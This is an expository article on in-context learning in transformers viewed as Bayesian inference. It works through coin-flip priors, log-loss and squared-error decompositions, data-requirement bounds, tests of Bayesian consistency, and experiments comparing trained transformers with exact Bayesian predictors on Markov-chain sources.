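# Transformers as Bayesian learners in context: how the range of pretraining tasks shapes what they infer from examples and rewards

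## What does it mean to learn in context as a Bayesian?

In-context learning is when a model improves at a task by using material in its input, with no change to the model itself. It drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. When a user wrote a few worked examples before a new case, GPT-3 often completed the new case correctly, although it had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. One explanation is that such a model approximates Bayesian inference, where its starting expectations come from training and the examples are evidence about which task the prompt poses. If this is right, the range of tasks in the training data limits what a model can learn from a prompt, whether the prompt contains examples or a record of past actions and rewards.

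### Fixed weights, changing context

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and most language models since, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In a language model, tokens are mostly fragments of words, but a token can also stand for a coin flip, a number or an action. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write the output as P_θ(x[t] | x[1:t−1]), the probability of token t given all the tokens before it. Here θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Multiplying these conditional probabilities for every token in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence.

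During pretraining, a network predicts the next token in a large stock of sequences. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually followed more probable, and it repeats this many thousands of times. The weights stay fixed once pretraining ends, so anything the model learns afterwards has to come from its context, the sequence it receives as input. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says that the weights store a general procedure, while the activations, the intermediate values the network computes afresh for each input, store what it has extracted from the current prompt. That information is lost when the prompt is removed.

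*The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), uses translation as its stock example. The prompt pairs "Happy New Year" with "Bonne année", then gives "Thank you" and leaves the French blank. As Zhao stresses, the interesting claim is that the examples specify a rule, and that the network infers it and applies it to the new case. A changed output alone would be little evidence of this, since any model's output changes when its input does.

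The Bayesian account of why next-token training produces this ability starts with *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In its example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Ordinary text rarely strings names and nationalities together in this way, but biographies tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model can predict the later sentences of a biography much better if it has already inferred what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues propose that the prompt triggers the same inference, from the text so far to a hidden property that its parts share.

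### Bayes' rule for an unknown task

Their model of training data has two steps. It first draws a hidden concept, then draws a document that depends on it. Later work usually uses the term "task" for one setting of the hidden quantity that generates a sequence, such as a coin's bias or the coefficients of a regression. The pretraining task distribution is the distribution from which the tasks for the training sequences are drawn.

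A Bayesian predictor needs a prior over tasks, which is the probability it gives to each task before it sees any context. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a given task would have produced the context at hand. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

p(task | context) = p(context | task) p(task) / Σ p(context | task′) p(task′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the tasks. The left-hand side is the posterior. To predict the next item, the Bayesian does not have to settle on a task. It averages the predictions of all the tasks, each with its posterior weight:

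p(next | context) = Σ p(next | task) p(task | context)

where the sum again runs over tasks. This average is the posterior predictive, and it is the quantity against which researchers compare transformers. (Where items depend on one another even within a task, as words do, the first factor becomes p(next | task, context). Coin flips do not need this.) Once the evidence has pushed nearly all the posterior weight onto one task, the average is almost identical to that task's own prediction. The Bayesian has then in effect selected a task, without any separate step of choosing one.

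### One coin, two priors

Two coin-flipping set-ups in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) show how much the prior matters. In both, each sequence has its own coin, with a fixed bias (probability of heads). Under the narrow prior, the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Under the broad prior, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose the context is two heads and one tail. A coin with bias 0.8 produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a coin with bias 0.2 produces it with probability 0.032. The priors are equal, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the first coin. This gives the coins posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the predicted probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the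 posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

Under the uniform prior, the sum over tasks becomes an integral, which gives a particular sequence of h heads and t tails probability h! t! / (h + t + 1)!. This is 1/12 for two heads and a tail, and 1/20 with another head added. The predicted probability that the next flip is heads is therefore (1/20) / (1/12) = 0.60. For any context, the same division gives (h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

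| Flips seen | Posterior weight on 0.8, narrow prior | Next flip heads, narrow prior | Next flip heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 heads, 1 tail | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | almost 1 | 0.80 | 0.598 |

In the last row, 60 heads in 100 flips suggests a bias near 0.6, and the uniform prior gives 0.598. The narrow prior gives 0.80, with odds of about a trillion to one against the only other bias it allows. Both calculations are correct. The narrow prior gave a bias of 0.6 zero probability, and Bayes' rule only multiplies prior probabilities, so no number of flips can raise that probability above zero. Longer contexts make the problem worse in one respect, because the predictor becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

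If we measure loss in bits, a predictor's loss on a flip is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. When the coin's bias is 0.6, a predictor stuck at 0.8 loses about 0.15 bits more per flip than one that uses the true bias. This gap doesn't shrink with more flips, so it adds up to roughly 40 bits over 256 flips. The narrow prior does help when it is correct. On coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, Feder and Urbanke found that it lowers a Bayesian's total loss by 2.29 bits over 256 predictions compared with the uniform prior. Most of that reduction comes early, while the predictor with the uniform prior is still estimating the bias.

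Trained networks can show the same lasting loss. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences in which every token encodes a pair of symbols that evolve independently. At test time they shuffled the labels, so the two symbols the network had learned to decode from each token no longer evolved independently. Nothing in the training family fits such data. In one setting, the theory predicted an extra loss of 2.24 bits per token that would persist however long the context was. After 1,024 tokens, an exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior had an extra loss of 2.30 bits per token, and the transformer had 2.31.

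Xie and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the training data. Anyone can check this assumption for coins, but nobody has listed a language model's training tasks, so it is hard even to say what checking would involve for such a model.

### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that transformers perform Bayesian inference in context combines three claims. The first, about output, is that the network's probabilities match those of some Bayesian predictor. The second, about mechanism, is that the network represents a posterior over tasks in its activations and uses it to predict. The third, about origin, is that the prior behind the predictions is the pretraining task distribution. The output claim can be true even if either of the others is false, and the evidence bears on each claim differently.

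Output is the easiest to test if the researchers designed the training distribution and can compute the exact answer. Feder and Urbanke did this for both coins. They trained a small two-layer transformer on 1.28 million sequences from each prior, then measured its total loss over 256 predictions on new sequences from the same prior. For the narrow prior, the transformer's loss was 0.0017 bits higher than the exact Bayesian's, with a standard error of 0.0013. For the uniform prior, the difference was −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. We should expect such a match if training goes well, because the posterior predictive minimizes the average training loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similarly small gap, below 0.01 on average over 1,000 test prompts, for a transformer that had to infer both the kind of problem and its hidden parameters.

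None of this shows how the network computes its predictions. As Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." The formula (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) needs only two counters and a division. A network that computed it would match the Bayesian with the uniform prior on every context without keeping a list of possible biases and their probabilities. One could reply that the two counts determine the whole posterior, so a network that stores them stores the posterior in compressed form. Whether that counts as representing a posterior depends on how one defines the term, which a comparison of losses cannot settle.

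Rival explanations of in-context learning often disagree only about mechanism. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists the Bayesian account alongside others, including the idea that the network's layers carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. These two accounts can predict the same output. Zhao notes that in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean equals the estimate from ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. A network could therefore approach a Bayesian's best guess through repeated small corrections, without representing any probabilities over tasks.

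*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) warns that a network may match the Bayesian's predictions through learned heuristics or memorized templates. To address this, it uses problems with a known posterior and too many possible contexts to memorize. This rules out memorized templates but is less effective against a good heuristic, which could still produce the right numbers another way. Evidence about mechanism therefore has to come from the network's activations, and the best evidence comes from altering them and watching the prediction change. Even a posterior found this way would not be a belief in the everyday sense. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper on causal learning, argues that correct posterior prediction leaves open how a learner acquired the content of its hypotheses and whether it believes them.

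A network can make exactly Bayesian predictions with a prior that doesn't come from its training distribution. For example, a network trained only on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 might see 60 heads in 100 flips and predict heads on the next flip with probability 0.598. That is the correct prediction under a uniform prior, but it is far from what a Bayesian would predict using the training distribution as the prior. Similarly, transformers trained on a large but finite set of tasks can behave as if their prior covered many more.

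Comparing predictions on short contexts does little to show which prior a network has. Both coin priors give heads a probability of 0.50 before the first flip, and after a single head they give 0.68 and 0.67. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, construct a starker case from regression. Two different priors over a pair of coefficients, updated on the same observation, produce posteriors with the same mean and so the same best guess for a new input, but the implied distribution of outcomes has one peak under one prior and two under the other.

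They avoid the problem by having the network generate its own data. Starting from an empty prompt, a coin-trained transformer produces a long run of flips, sampling each from its own prediction and adding it to the context. If the network behaves as a Bayesian, each run looks like flips of a single coin whose bias was drawn from the prior, and the share of heads approximates that bias. A histogram of these shares over many runs approximates the prior, or the posterior if the runs start from a real prompt. Aswadi and colleagues applied this to a network trained on coins with uniform biases. The empty-prompt histogram was nearly flat, and after a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips the histogram closely followed the exact posterior. A network that had learned the narrow prior should give two clusters, around 0.2 and 0.8.

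The procedure uses only predictions, so it reveals little about how the network computes them. For coins, though, it shows that predictions over long enough sequences can identify the prior. It also assumes that the order of the flips doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, which is only approximately true for a trained network.

Language models are harder to test because there is no agreed list of tasks behind a corpus of web text, and so no exact posterior predictive to compare a model's output with. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies a major obstacle to making in-context learning more Bayesian: we neither know nor control the hidden variable. It proposes putting several related datasets into the context so that the model can infer the prior from its input. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines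 both the behaviour and the internal states of language models. It treats the Bayesian reading of in-context learning as common but disputed, and cites 2024 work by Falck and colleagues, who derived a condition that any Bayesian's predictions must meet when order does not matter and found language models that violate it.

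## Why would training to predict the next item produce Bayesian predictions?

Next-token training can produce Bayesian predictions without an explicit prior or posterior because each training sequence comes from its own newly drawn task, and the network receives the sequence without the task.

We can see this by counting training sequences under the narrow coin prior, where a coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with a head: 400 from coins with bias 0.8 and 100 from coins with bias 0.2. The next flip is also a head in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100. So 340 of the 500 sequences, or 68%, continue with a second head, and 0.68 is the posterior predictive probability. We get this number without applying Bayes' rule because the sequences that begin with a head already contain the two coins in their posterior proportions, 4 to 1. The network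 therefore only has to match the frequency in the data to make the Bayesian prediction. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, call such data "Bayes-filtered".

### Log loss and squared error

Log loss rewards this matching. For a given context, let p(x) be the posterior predictive probability that the next item is x, and let q(x) be the network's probability. Over all the sequences that share the context, the network's average loss is −Σ p(x) log q(x), which splits into two parts:

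−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The part without q is the Bayesian predictor's own loss, which no change to the network can reduce. The part with q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of q from p, the average extra loss from predicting with q when the items really follow p. It is never negative. Since ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when q and p agree on every item. Averaging over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

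expected loss of any predictor = expected loss of the Bayesian + average KL divergence from the Bayesian

Jeon, Lee and colleagues prove this in a few lines in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024), and Feder and Urbanke use it to interpret a transformer's extra loss as the distance between its predictions and the Bayesian ones. After one head, the Bayesian predictor with the narrow coin prior gives the next head a probability of 0.68 and has an average loss of 0.904 bits. A network that predicts 0.60 has an average loss of 0.924 bits, and the difference of 0.02 bits is the KL divergence between the two predictions.

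Whatever process produced the data, log loss is lowest when the predictions equal the true conditional probabilities of the next item. These probabilities are a Bayesian posterior predictive over tasks if the data are a mixture over tasks. The coin data are such a mixture by design, but it is a hypothesis that web text is one too.

Many regression experiments use squared error instead. Suppose f is the true value at a new input and m is the network's prediction. For a given context,

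average of (f − m)² = posterior variance of f + (m − posterior mean of f)²

so the best prediction is the posterior mean. Wakayama and Suzuki, in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the average of the last term the Bayes gap. Better pretraining can shrink the Bayes gap, whereas only more examples in the context can shrink the posterior variance. Squared error is also a weaker constraint than log loss, because it fixes the mean and leaves the rest of the posterior predictive open. A network could give perfect best guesses and contain no usable information about how uncertain they are.

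### Where the argument came from

The argument reached transformers from meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know where a learner's sense of what is plausible comes from. For example, nearly everyone expects the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 to continue with 5, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits it and continues with 29. They argue that a learner can acquire such preferences from how often it encounters different tasks. They describe training as approximating the average loss over the prior by repeatedly drawing a task, drawing a sequence from that task and computing the loss, then averaging the results.

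They also limit the extra loss a Bayesian predictor incurs by not knowing the task. The probability it gives a whole sequence is a sum over tasks, so it is at least p(task) × p(sequence | task) for the true task. Its total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the task, is therefore at most −log₂ p(task) bits. With two equally likely coins, this is one bit, however long the sequence. If the true task has a prior probability of zero, the formula gives no limit, which is why the loss can keep adding up when a coin has a bias that the prior excludes.

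Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language, where nobody designed the tasks. They model each pretraining document with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The document's concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. Pretraining text is a mixture of these models, and a network that exactly fits the mixture predicts each token with the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over concepts.

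Inferring the concept from a prompt is difficult because a prompt doesn't look like a document. In the prompt about names and nationalities, each nationality is immediately followed by another name. Such transitions are improbable under every concept, including the right one, and some wrong concept might fit them better. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the evidence inside an example with an upper limit on how far the transitions between examples can favour a wrong concept. They measure the evidence by adding up, token by token, the KL divergence between the right concept's predictions and the wrong concept's. If the evidence is larger than the limit for every wrong concept, then as the number of examples grows, the posterior concentrates on the right concept and the most probable answer becomes the best possible one.

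Suppose each example favours the right concept by 3 bits on average, and the seams can cancel at most 2 of those bits. Each example then adds at least 1 bit on average, so twenty examples multiply the odds in favour of the right concept by about a million. Longer examples contain more evidence while the limit for the seams stays the same, so making examples longer should help, as well as adding more of them.

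Xie and colleagues tested this on synthetic text. They trained networks on 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in total, from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. It stayed flat when pretraining contained a single concept, and in-context learning also failed when pretraining contained every possible transition at random. The documents therefore had to share hidden structure, not just contain varied tokens. In one setting, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format causes the initial drop.

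The theorem covers only the most probable answer, in the limit of infinitely many examples, for a network that fits its pretraining distribution perfectly, so it doesn't establish that a real network's probabilities are right after five examples.

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the same argument into a method. Bayesian prediction usually requires a formula for the posterior or a slow approximation to it, but their method requires only the ability to sample from the prior. They choose a prior, draw a task from it, draw a dataset from the task, hide some of the labels and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the dataset. After training on many such datasets, the transformer, which they call a prior-data fitted network, takes a real dataset as its context and returns predictions in one pass.

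The first test used Gaussian processes, priors over functions for which an exact formula exists when the settings are known. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The second test made the settings unknown, which removes the exact formula. The log-loss identity still allows methods to be compared, because the one with the lowest loss on data from the prior is also the closest to the true posterior predictive, even if nobody can compute it. The transformer had a lower loss than both standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster per dataset. Most of the computation happens earlier, during training, which is why people call this amortized inference.

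Later work has also used priors chosen for the purpose. *Universal priors* (2026) applies the approach to empirical Bayes problems, which involve estimating many quantities drawn from the same unknown distribution. It finds that the trained transformer comes close to the exact Bayesian estimator in cases simple enough to compute. For language models, Xie and colleagues' theorem left open how much pretraining and how long a prompt the argument needs.

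### How much data does it take?

Jeon and colleagues object that Xie and colleagues' assumptions are contrived and do not explain how a short prompt can be enough. Their own analysis considers M documents of T tokens each. All the documents share some structure, such as a grammar or a set of possible tasks, and each document also has its own task. They show that an ideal Bayesian's average loss per token is the sum of three parts:

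- the randomness that would remain even if the task were known;
- the information the corpus gives about the shared structure, divided by MT;
- the information a document gives about its own task once the shared structure is known, divided by T.

The bits needed to learn the shared structure are spread over every document, so with a large corpus they come to very few per token. The model can infer a document's task only from that document, but identifying one of N possible tasks takes at most log₂ N bits. For a million tasks that is about 20 bits, or 0.2 bits per token over a 100-token prompt. A short prompt can be enough because the model did the much larger job of learning what each task involves during pretraining, and now only has to identify which task it has been given.

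In Jeon and colleagues' main example, each task is itself a transformer with its own weights, and the result depends on the same tasks recurring. They choose a prior under which a corpus contains far fewer distinct tasks than N. If nearly every document came from a new and unrelated transformer, little of what was learned in pretraining would carry over to new documents. Their main results describe a Bayesian learner that learns perfectly from the entire corpus, and a network trained by gradient descent may do worse.

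Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a trained network, although a simplified one that gives every example in the context equal attention. This is reasonable in their setting, since the order of the examples carries no information. Pretraining uses N prompts of length p, each with a freshly drawn regression function, and the network summarizes the context with m learned features. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that the expected Bayes gap is at most

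m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where d is the number of coordinates in one example and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian's prediction varies with the context. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data to fit. Longer prompts help with fitting them, but they do nothing for the 1/N term. Since every pretraining prompt has its own function, N is also the number of tasks, so this bound already suggests that a longer look at the same tasks cannot fully replace new ones.

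Wakayama and Suzuki compared this formula with the behaviour of a standard transformer. A curve that combined N and p as the bound suggests explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while a curve in N alone explained 3% and one in p alone explained 2%. This is a fairly easy test for the combined curve, because N and p both varied in the pooled data. Wakayama and Suzuki treat the result as support for the general shape of the bound and make no claim about its exact exponents.

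Wakayama and Suzuki's other main result concerns mixtures of task types, such as linear and non-linear regression. If each new example gives evidence against the wrong types on average, the error from not knowing the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error is at most the smallest worst-case error that any method designed for the true type can achieve. A type's share of pretraining matters when there are few examples, because part of the bound is multiplied by (1 − share)/share, which is 99 for a type that made up 1% of the prompts. They conclude that tests with few examples mostly measure whether a model recognizes the type of task, and that longer prompts measure how well it learns within the type.

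### What the argument assumes

The log-loss argument identifies the best predictor. Whether a particular network gets there depends on several further conditions.

**Enough capacity.** Müller and colleagues prove an exact match only if some setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive. Otherwise the best available network is the one with the smallest average KL divergence from it, which may behave quite differently on particular contexts. Feder and Urbanke found a suggestive case with tokens that encode hidden pairs of symbols. Their two-layer networks lost a little more than a Bayesian that ignores the pairs, while eight-layer networks with more training came close to the Bayesian that takes them into account. A network that is too small can therefore look like a Bayesian with a cruder prior. (Size and training changed together in this comparison, so it cannot separate their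 effects.)

**Enough data.** The derivation averages over all the sequences that the prior could produce, but a real training set is finite, and most possible sequences of 100 flips occur in it once or never. A network flexible enough to minimize the training loss exactly could give probability 1 to whatever followed each sequence, which would be useless on new ones. The loss alone therefore doesn't make the network treat 60 heads in one order like 60 heads in another. That has to come from the bias of the architecture and training procedure towards some prediction rules over others, in other words a prior over predictors. Feder and Urbanke describe two sources of excess loss in a transformer: it has to find the Bayesian predictor across sequences, among the rules its architecture favours, and it has to find the task within each sequence.

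Pretraining also has to draw fresh tasks. If it reuses a fixed list, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only that list. Feder and Urbanke argue that if the data source itself keeps changing, there is no well-defined Bayesian predictor for the network to match.

Wakayama and Suzuki's bound assumes that the network has reached the lowest possible loss on its training set, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Zhao points out that proving a transformer can represent a learning rule does not prove that training will find it. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for web text, so the final training loss doesn't show how far a network is from it.

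**Test prompts need to resemble the training sequences.** The average KL divergence weights each context by how often pretraining produces it. A context that pretraining never produces has zero weight, so the network can predict anything there without affecting its loss. If the context has zero probability under every task, Bayes' rule doesn't give an answer either, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero.

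The training loss also barely constrains predictions in rare contexts. Under the narrow coin prior, about one sequence in a million has 60 heads in the first 100 flips. A network that then predicted 0.598 instead of the Bayesian 0.80 would lose an extra 0.13 bits on the next flip, but the context is so rare that this adds almost nothing to the expected loss. In a training set of 1.28 million sequences, the size Feder and Urbanke used for their coins, only one or two would have 60 heads after 100 flips, so the network's prediction in this context depends mostly on how it generalizes from more common counts.

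Length can take a network outside its training distribution too. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a follow-up to Ortega and colleagues' work, reports that every model it tested got worse on sequences longer than those in training. Bayes' rule applies at any length, so this suggests that the networks had learned an approximation fitted to familiar lengths. Wakayama and Suzuki show that if the inputs change but the tasks stay the same, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. When Xie and colleagues tested a transformer on prompts from five concepts absent from pretraining, in-context learning failed.

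Prompts made of worked examples are unusual text, and Xie and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal pretraining loss can differ widely in accuracy on them. Two of their transformers, with 12 and 16 layers, had the same validation loss of 1.33 but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. The error ranges overlap, so this pair is weak evidence. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one item at a time, provides stronger evidence. Its validation loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, but its in-context accuracy was 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that its design resembles the hidden Markov models that generated the text. A departure from the Bayesian target can even help when the pretraining prior excludes the new task.

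## How close do trained transformers come to exact Bayesian prediction?

When researchers choose the pretraining task distribution, they can calculate the exact posterior predictive for a context and compare a trained transformer's probabilities with it. Feder and Urbanke measure the gap in bits, as the transformer's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's. A predictor's regret is its expected extra loss on the next item compared with one that is given the task. The Bayesian predictor also has some regret because it must infer the task from the context. If the test tasks come from the pretraining distribution, the gap is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

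The gap can be negative when a test uses only one task. On coins with bias 0.4, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.4 beats the Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior, but it does badly on most other coins. A negative gap on one task therefore doesn't mean that the predictor is better across the pretraining distribution.

### Tests that need no known prior

Other tests check properties that Bayesian predictions have under any prior. The simplest apply to exchangeable data, where every reordering of a sequence has the same probability. Flips of a single coin with unknown bias are exchangeable, as are the examples in a typical regression experiment, but the words of a sentence are not.

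One such test is to shuffle the context. A Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data makes the same prediction whatever the order of the items, so a transformer whose prediction changes when the items are shuffled departs from Bayesian behaviour.

A stricter test uses the sufficient statistic, a summary of the context that keeps all its information about the task. Two contexts with the same summary must lead to the same prediction. For coins, the summary is the number of heads and tails, so this test adds nothing to shuffling. It does add something when the task is a single regression coefficient and each output is the coefficient times the input, plus Gaussian noise of known variance. The summary is then two sums, one of the squared inputs and one of each input times its output. The input-output pairs (3, 2) and (4, 1) give sums of 25 and 10, and so do (5, 2) and (0, 7). A Bayesian makes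 the same predictions after either set, whatever its prior over the coefficient.

The idea extends to data in which order matters. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one, so the summary is the first token and the count of each transition from one token to the next. The contexts AABA and ABAA both start with A and contain one A-to-A, one A-to-B and one B-to-A transition. A Bayesian predictor for Markov chains must therefore make the same prediction after both.

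The martingale property relates a predictor's current prediction to its later ones. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian's current prediction equals the average of its later predictions over continuations that it generates itself. Take the uniform-prior coin after two heads and one tail, when the predicted probability of heads is 0.6. Another head would raise it to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. Weighting these by the predictor's own probabilities gives

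0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

The two sides have to agree because the next flip and the one after it are equally likely to be heads, given the flips seen so far.

Now consider a rule that exaggerates the majority and predicts heads with probability h²/(h² + t²) after h heads and t tails. After two heads and a tail, it predicts 4/5 = 0.80. Another head would raise this to 9/10, and a tail would lower it to 4/8. The average one step later is

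0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82

so the rule fails. It uses only the counts, which means that shuffling the context would never have exposed it. The failure also proves that no prior over coins could produce the rule. It gives a head followed by a tail a probability of 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, and a tail followed by a head a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, but these two sequences are equally likely for any coin.

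Conversely, a rule can satisfy the martingale property but change its prediction when the context is shuffled. Suppose a predictor moves its probability of heads one-fifth of the way towards 1 after each head, and one-fifth of the way towards 0 after each tail. From 0.6 it goes to 0.68 or 0.48, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.6, so the martingale property holds. The order of the flips still matters because the rule gives recent flips more weight than old ones.

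A predictor can pass all of these tests without having learned anything. One that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes, because it matches a Bayesian that is certain the coin is fair. Bayesian predictors with the narrow prior (biases of 0.2 or 0.8) or the uniform prior also pass. The tests can therefore show that a predictor isn't Bayesian under any prior, but they can't identify the prior of one that passes. They are most useful for models such as language models, whose pretraining task distribution nobody can write down.

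### Sequences with hidden structure

In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke compared trained transformers with an exact Bayesian predictor in unusual detail. This predictor, which they call informed Bayes, uses the correct family of data sources and the correct prior over each source's parameters, but has to infer the parameters that generated each sequence.

Coins are the easiest case. For exact Bayesian predictors, the narrow prior had an advantage of 2.290 bits over the uniform one. For two transformers trained on those priors, the advantage was 2.293 bits, with a standard error of 0.015. The transformers had the same design and were tested on the same flips, so the advantage must come from what each had learned about its prior.

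The other sources are Markov chains with up to 64 tokens. A network that learned separately what follows each token would need very long contexts, but most of these sources have further structure that a predictor can exploit:

- With a known encoding, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols with eight possible values each. The two symbols evolve independently, and the correspondence between pairs and tokens is the same in every sequence.
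- With a hidden encoding, 16 tokens stand for pairs in which one symbol has two possible values and the other has eight. Every sequence has its own random correspondence, so a predictor has to work out from the context which tokens share a symbol.
- In the shared-base source, some of the 64 tokens are generally common and others generally rare, and this ranking influences what follows every token. Transitions out of one token are therefore evidence about transitions out of another.
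- The uniform-base source is a control with no such ranking.
- In pooled training, each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token sources, with equal probability and no label.

A setting called depth controls how much of the probability after each token goes to a few favoured successors.

With the known encoding, a two-layer transformer's gap was between 0.004 and 0.009 bits after 1,024 tokens. The gap was much larger earlier, reaching 0.124 bits after 32 tokens in one setting, and four-layer networks cut the worst gap to just under 0.05 bits. Feder and Urbanke also recorded the shortest tested context length at which each predictor's regret fell to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 bits, in four settings. The transformer and informed Bayes reached the target at the same length in six of the twelve comparisons. In the other six, the transformer needed the next tested length, or about 20% more tokens.

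The hidden encoding is much harder. Informed Bayes sums over all 259,459,200 distinct correspondences, which no network of this size could do by brute force. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 0.038 bits, and a Bayesian that ignores the pairs had 0.124. Two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134 in two training runs, while eight-layer transformers had 0.040 in both.

The eight-layer networks also had four times as much training, but more training alone did not help the small networks much. After the same 25.6 million sequences, the two-layer networks still had regrets of 0.128 and 0.120. Four-layer networks with this much training reached 0.107 in one run and 0.056 in the other, so at this size the result depended heavily on the random seed. The larger networks were also wider, and the eight-layer ones followed a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison does not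 isolate the effect of depth.

The match is also closer at 1,024 tokens than earlier in the sequence. After 256 tokens, the eight-layer networks had gaps of 0.025 and 0.022 bits, about ten times as large as at the end. At that point the context favours some correspondences but doesn't identify a single one, so the exact prediction is an average over many of them. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this average is the hardest part to imitate. Over all 1,024 predictions, informed Bayes loses 27.5 bits because it doesn't know the encoding. The maximum loss for that many possible encodings is about 28 bits. The eight-layer transformers lost another 9.6 and 8.5 bits.

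Larger networks also did better on the shared-base source. After 64 tokens, two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.22 bits, while eight-layer networks all had gaps below 0.007 bits. In pooled training, the Bayesian prediction is the average of the three families' predictions, weighted by each family's posterior probability. Four-layer networks came within 0.005 and 0.0025 bits of this average after four tokens.

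### Four predictions beyond the learning curve

Feder and Urbanke then worked out how informed Bayes should respond in four more situations and measured how the transformers responded, without retraining them. All values in the table are in bits.

| Test | Theoretical value | Informed Bayes, same sequences | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret with shuffled token labels, depth 1 | 0.966 (long-run limit) | 1.039 | 1.040 |
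| Regret with shuffled token labels, depth 4 | 2.237 (long-run limit) | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra regret after both symbols' transition tables change | 0.345 (twice the effect of one change) | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Saving over a uniform guess after a token's first appearance | none | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Saving from using token order | none | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The first test shuffles the token labels of the known-encoding source, so that the two decoded symbols are no longer independent. The regret of informed Bayes approaches the information it loses by predicting them separately:

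H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

Here U and V are the current decoded symbols, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty. At both depths, informed Bayes was still slightly above this limit after 1,024 tokens, and the transformer stayed close to informed Bayes. The transformer again matched informed Bayes less closely on shorter contexts. At depth 4, after 32 tokens, the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.209 bits higher than that of informed Bayes, and the regret of four-layer networks was 0.062 bits higher.

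In the test of a changing source, one or both symbols switch to a new transition table after 256 tokens, and neither predictor receives a signal that this has happened. Informed Bayes handles the symbols separately, so two changes should add exactly twice as much regret as one. The transformer came close to this, with 0.350 bits of extra regret after two changes, compared with 0.345 for twice its extra regret after one. As Feder and Urbanke acknowledge, any predictor that treats the two symbols separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The direct comparison is better evidence for Bayesian prediction. After both tables had changed, the transformer's total regret at 1,024 tokens was 0.416 bits, and that of informed Bayes was 0.417.

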